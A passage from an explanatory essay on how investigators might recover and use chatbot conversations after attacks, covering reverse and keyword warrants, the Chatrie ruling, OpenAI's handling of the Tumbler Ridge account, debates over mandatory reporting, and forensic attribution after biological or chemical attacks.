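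A provider without ties to the United States may not give records directly to American police. Police would then have to ask the provider's government for help, which can take months, and a deleted conversation may be permanently erased in the meantime. The Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, lets one member country ask another to preserve data quickly while the formal request goes through. China has not joined it, and Chinese law requires companies to get official approval before they give data stored in China to foreign police. An American investigator who needed records from a Chinese chatbot company might have to rely on the suspect's phone.

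When a model runs on the user's own computer, nobody else has an account record, a safety flag or a copy of the conversations held under a preservation order. The computer may hold the model's files, settings and saved conversations, and other records may show when the user downloaded the model. To prove what the user asked it, investigators would need a saved conversation, a fragment of one in the computer's memory or the user's own notes.

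A seized model has one advantage over a company's chatbot. It is the exact version the suspect had, and no company can change or retire it. If some of the suspect's questions survive in a notebook, examiners can put them to the same model, with the same settings, as often as they like.

### Starting from the question instead of the person

When police have no suspect, they might use a reverse search, asking a provider to identify users who asked about a certain subject. The 2025 warrant in Maine was also a reverse search, but the agents there already had the text of a prompt written by the man they were looking for.

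If police had not identified the bomber, they would know much less. A laboratory might identify a material in the debris, but investigators would not know whether the bomber had asked a chatbot about it or how he had phrased the question. OpenAI could search its stored conversations for a word, but that would miss misspellings and paraphrases. It could also use software that scores each conversation by how closely its meaning matches a description. This would find paraphrases, but the resulting ranked list would have no natural cutoff, so somebody would have to choose one.

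That list could include many innocent people. Suppose, for illustration, that one ChatGPT user in a million asks about the material in a given week (nobody outside OpenAI knows the real rate). With 900 million weekly users, that is 900 people a week. If police searched back over the 115 days in the Palm Springs case, and different people asked each week, the list would have nearly 15,000 names. Most of them would presumably be hunters, students, novelists and people who had watched a documentary on the subject.

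Police could shorten the list by limiting the dates or the area, but each limit requires a guess about the attacker. A search limited to one week would have included Livelsberger's questions but missed Bartkus's. A search limited to Nevada might have missed Livelsberger, who lived in Colorado and was planning a drive through several states.

Searching for a rare combination of topics works better, such as Livelsberger's questions about explosives, guns and anonymous phones. But police knew he had asked about all three because they already had his log. An investigator with only a burnt truck would have had little reason to choose that combination.

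A judge could limit the damage by approving the search in stages. The provider would first disclose only how many accounts matched. If three matched, the judge might let police read the relevant conversations with the names removed, and then learn the name of one account holder. If 15,000 matched, police would have to narrow the search or give it up.

### Location warrants, keyword warrants and *Chatrie*

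The nearest US Supreme Court precedent concerns geofence warrants. Police use these warrants to ask a company which phones were in a certain area at a certain time, whereas police seeking a traditional warrant have usually identified a suspect first, as Stevens & Lee's *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy* explains. A geofence warrant is a reverse search that starts from a place instead of a question.

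In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Police got a warrant for Google's records of phones nearby around that time. Google first gave them data on 19 users, without their names. Police narrowed the list to nine and then to three, and obtained the identities of those three, including Okello Chatrie, without going back to a judge.

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* that police had conducted a search under the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the vote was 6 to 3. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do". Justice Samuel Alito dissented.

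In *Chatrie*, the Court sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether the geofence warrant was reasonable, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026). The Court did not ban such warrants. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the majority left open whether the warrant had probable cause and was specific enough. Those are the hardest questions for a reverse search.

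The Court did not rule on chatbots either. In 2018 it had already protected days or months of location records held by phone companies, and *Chatrie* extended that protection to a few hours of data, as UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains. A judge could limit both rulings to records of people's movements. But Kagan's reasoning fits chatbots fairly well, because people now routinely type private questions into apps on their phones, and the answers may reveal more than a location. The government's argument that users forfeit their privacy by sharing a conversation with OpenAI is weaker than it was before June 2026.

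Courts have also considered keyword warrants, which require a search engine to identify users who searched for a certain term. After an arson attack in Denver killed five people in 2020, police asked Google who had searched for the address of the house in the preceding 15 days. In *People v. Seymour* (2023), the Colorado Supreme Court allowed the evidence because officers had acted in good faith, but it did not approve such warrants in general. In *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025), several justices of Pennsylvania's highest court reasoned that people have no expectation of privacy in ordinary web searches, a position that *Chatrie* makes harder to defend.

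Searching user records for a private address is a much better way to find a suspect than searching for the name of an explosive. Hardly anyone looks up a stranger's house, and the person who did so in the Denver case needed to find that particular one. Thousands of people may ask about the same explosive for reasons unrelated to a bombing.

The number of innocent people affected also troubles civil liberties groups. *Victory! Supreme Court Says Constitution Protects People’s Location Data* (2026), from the digital rights organisation EFF, describes geofence warrants as a dragnet that catches people who merely happened to be near a crime. A search for everyone who had asked about a chemical could expose more than location, since police would read what those people wrote.

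### The account OpenAI banned in Canada

Providers can sometimes find a dangerous user before police have a suspect. After the Las Vegas explosion, OpenAI created an internal channel called AutoInvestigator. An employee told The New York Times, in an article carried by The Star, that an automated system assesses ChatGPT activity and creates an alert when a user seems to be moving towards something more alarming.

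In June 2025 OpenAI's system flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar, a user in British Columbia who had discussed gun violence in conversations. Staff reviewed the account and considered telling police, but saw no credible and imminent plan. OpenAI banned the account without reporting it. In February 2026 Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge and then herself. The German broadcaster DW reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting police.

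OpenAI explained its decision in a letter to Canadian ministers on 26 February. O'Leary (2026), its vice president of global policy, wrote that the company had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user planning violence may not tell ChatGPT the target, means and timing. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account to police under the new criteria. That is a notable admission, although such a judgement is easier for a company that already knows the outcome.

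The letter also shows how much a provider depends on having a suspect's name. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who returned, but it did not find Van Rootselaar's second account until her name became public after the shooting. OpenAI then passed the account to police. If the company could not connect two accounts of a person it had already banned, it would probably struggle to find an unknown bomber among hundreds of millions of users.

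Monitoring might also have missed the 2025 bombers. The Las Vegas sheriff doubted that Livelsberger's questions could have raised any flags. Bartkus's conversation, as prosecutors describe it, sounds more alarming, but nobody has said whether his provider had a system like OpenAI's.

After an attack with no suspect, a provider could start by searching the accounts its systems had already flagged for the relevant kind of violence. That would be a much smaller group than everyone who had used a certain word, but the search would miss any attacker whose questions had looked harmless.

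### Should companies have to report users to the police?

Tim Marple, the former OpenAI investigator, thinks police, not company employees, should decide which threats are credible. He proposes that chatbot companies file suspicious-activity reports, as banks do when a transaction may involve a crime. He also thinks a chatbot conversation is easier to judge than a search for "how to bomb", because the user has written much more.

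His strongest argument is probably that OpenAI is reluctant to volunteer evidence against its own product, since a legal duty would give it less choice about whether to do so.

Sean Zadig, Yahoo's chief information security officer, believes companies have at least an ethical obligation to act on what they learn, but he opposes forcing them to do police work. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not by a private company looking through its own records. If a law requires the company to search on the government's behalf, a court may treat the company as a government agent and rule the search unconstitutional, and prosecutors could lose the evidence.

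The strength of the objection depends on how legislators write the reporting duty. Federal law already requires online companies to report child sexual abuse material they discover, but not to look for it, and courts still mostly treat those companies as private parties. A similar law for violent threats might survive. Marple's comparison with banks is riskier because banks must monitor their customers as well as report them, and people have a stronger claim to privacy in their conversations than in their bank records.

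A company that must report what it finds, but has no duty to look, can avoid reporting by looking less. Lior (2026) raises this problem in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* but expects courts to reject wilful blindness. She favours a narrow duty to protect or warn, modelled on *Tarasoff*, the California case that made therapists responsible for protecting people their patients threaten. In *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings* (Lior, 2026), the duty would begin only after an automated system had flagged a user and a person had reviewed the case.

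The Tumbler Ridge account would have met both conditions. The *Tarasoff* comparison is less exact, because the patient in that case had named his intended victim to a professional trained to assess him. In TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*, law professor Bryan Choi says that under current law a chatbot lacks the "special relationship" a therapist has with a patient. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, adds that existing technology can't reliably tell a novelist from a scientist or a person planning a crime. He would look for patterns across many sessions instead of judging single statements.

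Mike German, a former FBI agent, worries about the volume of reports. Police can do little with reports that are not "timely, relevant and actionable", he told the newspaper. For comparison, American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. Investigators don't follow up most of them when they arrive, but search them later, when they have a name or an account number.

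A store of chatbot reports might be useful in the same way after an attack. It would also keep the private thoughts of many harmless people in a government database for years, a serious intrusion for leads that police may rarely need. A duty to report only cases that a human reviewer considers serious seems more defensible than a bank-style system, though it would leave much of the judgement to the companies that Marple distrusts.

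### What has changed since Tumbler Ridge

Most of the changes so far are company policies. OpenAI promised Canada direct contacts for police and better detection of returning users. The office of Canada's AI minister said that by September 2026 the company was in touch with the national police force's cybercrime centre and had reviewed past cases. The office added that it was too early to call these steps sufficient. *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) describes another feature, which OpenAI introduced in May and which can alert a friend or relative whom an adult user has chosen. The feature covers self-harm, not attacks on others.

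Canada's government introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June 2026. Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026) explains that the bill would create a Digital Safety Commission to enforce new duties on online services. Chatbot companies would have to reduce the risk of harmful content and have protocols for conversations about suicide or violence. CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026) reported that the bill had not become law by 29 September.

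The bill would not require companies to report violent content to police. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, criticised this omission in Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, a Canadian research group, argues that a reporting requirement can't be the only solution, because it threatens privacy and doesn't address how companies design their chatbots.

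Courts may move faster than Parliament. On 21 September British Columbia sued OpenAI in California, alleging that it should have warned police. Bruno (2026) points out in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* that nobody outside the company can currently examine its threshold for a referral. Whoever wins, the lawsuit could make some of that information public.

### After a biological or chemical attack

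Unlike a bombing, a biological attack may look like an ordinary outbreak. In 1984, members of a religious commune in Oregon contaminated restaurant food with salmonella and made 751 people ill. *A Large Community Outbreak of Salmonellosis Caused by Intentional Contamination of Restaurant Salad Bars* (Török et al., 1997) describes how a criminal investigation established the cause more than a year later. A strain from the commune's laboratory was indistinguishable from the one that had made people ill.

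If those attackers had consulted a chatbot and deleted the conversation, a provider with today's 30-day limit would have erased it long before anyone suspected a crime. A provider with an 18-month limit might have kept it barely long enough.

Investigators may take years to name a suspect, even when they recognise an attack quickly. Anthrax letters posted in September and October 2001 killed five people. The FBI investigated one scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom the government later cleared, before it publicly identified Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist, in August 2008. By then Ivins was dead, and nearly seven years had passed since the first letters. Conversations flagged at the time of the letters would have been well past Anthropic's two-year retention limit, and their safety scores would have been close to the seven-year limit.

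FBI scientists used genetic analysis to link the anthrax to a flask in Ivins's laboratory. But the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation of the 2001 Anthrax Letters* (2011) found that the science alone could not definitively establish where the anthrax had come from. Investigators also relied on records of who had been in the laboratory and when.

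Newer methods are designed to identify who engineered an organism. Alley and colleagues (2020), in *A machine learning toolkit for genetic engineering attribution to facilitate biosecurity*, trained a system to match engineered DNA to the laboratory that made it. It picked the correct laboratory from more than 1,300 about 70% of the time. But the system needs examples of each laboratory's earlier work, so it would be of little help in identifying a person working alone for the first time, for whom a chatbot's help might matter most.

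Victims of a chemical attack usually fall ill quickly, so investigators know sooner that something has happened, but they may still suspect the wrong person. When a cult released sarin in the Japanese city of Matsumoto in 1994, police focused on Yoshiyuki Kono, a resident who kept chemicals at home and whose wife was among the victims. They learned that the cult was responsible only after it attacked the Tokyo subway nine months later. A reverse search could produce many more suspects like Kono, each with an innocent reason for asking about a chemical.

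Impurities can help trace the material itself. *Impurity Profiling to Match a Nerve Agent to Its Precursor Source for Chemical Forensics Applications* (Fraga et al., 2011) showed that some impurities carry over from a starting material into the finished product. Investigators need a sample of the suspected starting material for comparison, so the method works best after police have found a workshop or a supplier.

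| Evidence that might replace an account record | What it could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic comparison of an organism | A likely source laboratory or culture | Who took or made it |
| Impurities in a chemical | A shared batch or starting material | Who mixed or released it |
| Purchase and DNA-order records | Who obtained materials | What the buyer intended |
| Laboratory access records | Who could have reached the source | Who did |
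| Video, packaging and phone location | Who delivered it | Where the knowledge came from |
| Notes and devices | What the suspect read, asked and planned | Whatever he kept elsewhere or deleted |

Some of these records remain after a chat is deleted. For example, the main association of DNA synthesis companies requires its members to keep order records for at least eight years.

A reverse search would be especially difficult after an outbreak. Police may not know when the attacker prepared, and people start asking chatbots about a disease as soon as it is in the news. The search would have to be limited to conversations from before the first news reports, and it would still return conversations from nurses, students and worried parents. Police would do better to start with conversations that a provider had already flagged for biological weapons, if the provider still had them.

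Only an attacker's notes and devices are likely to show whether he used AI, and investigators usually obtain them after identifying him by other means. By then, it could be too late to learn what he had asked a chatbot, even if they can prove he carried out the attack.
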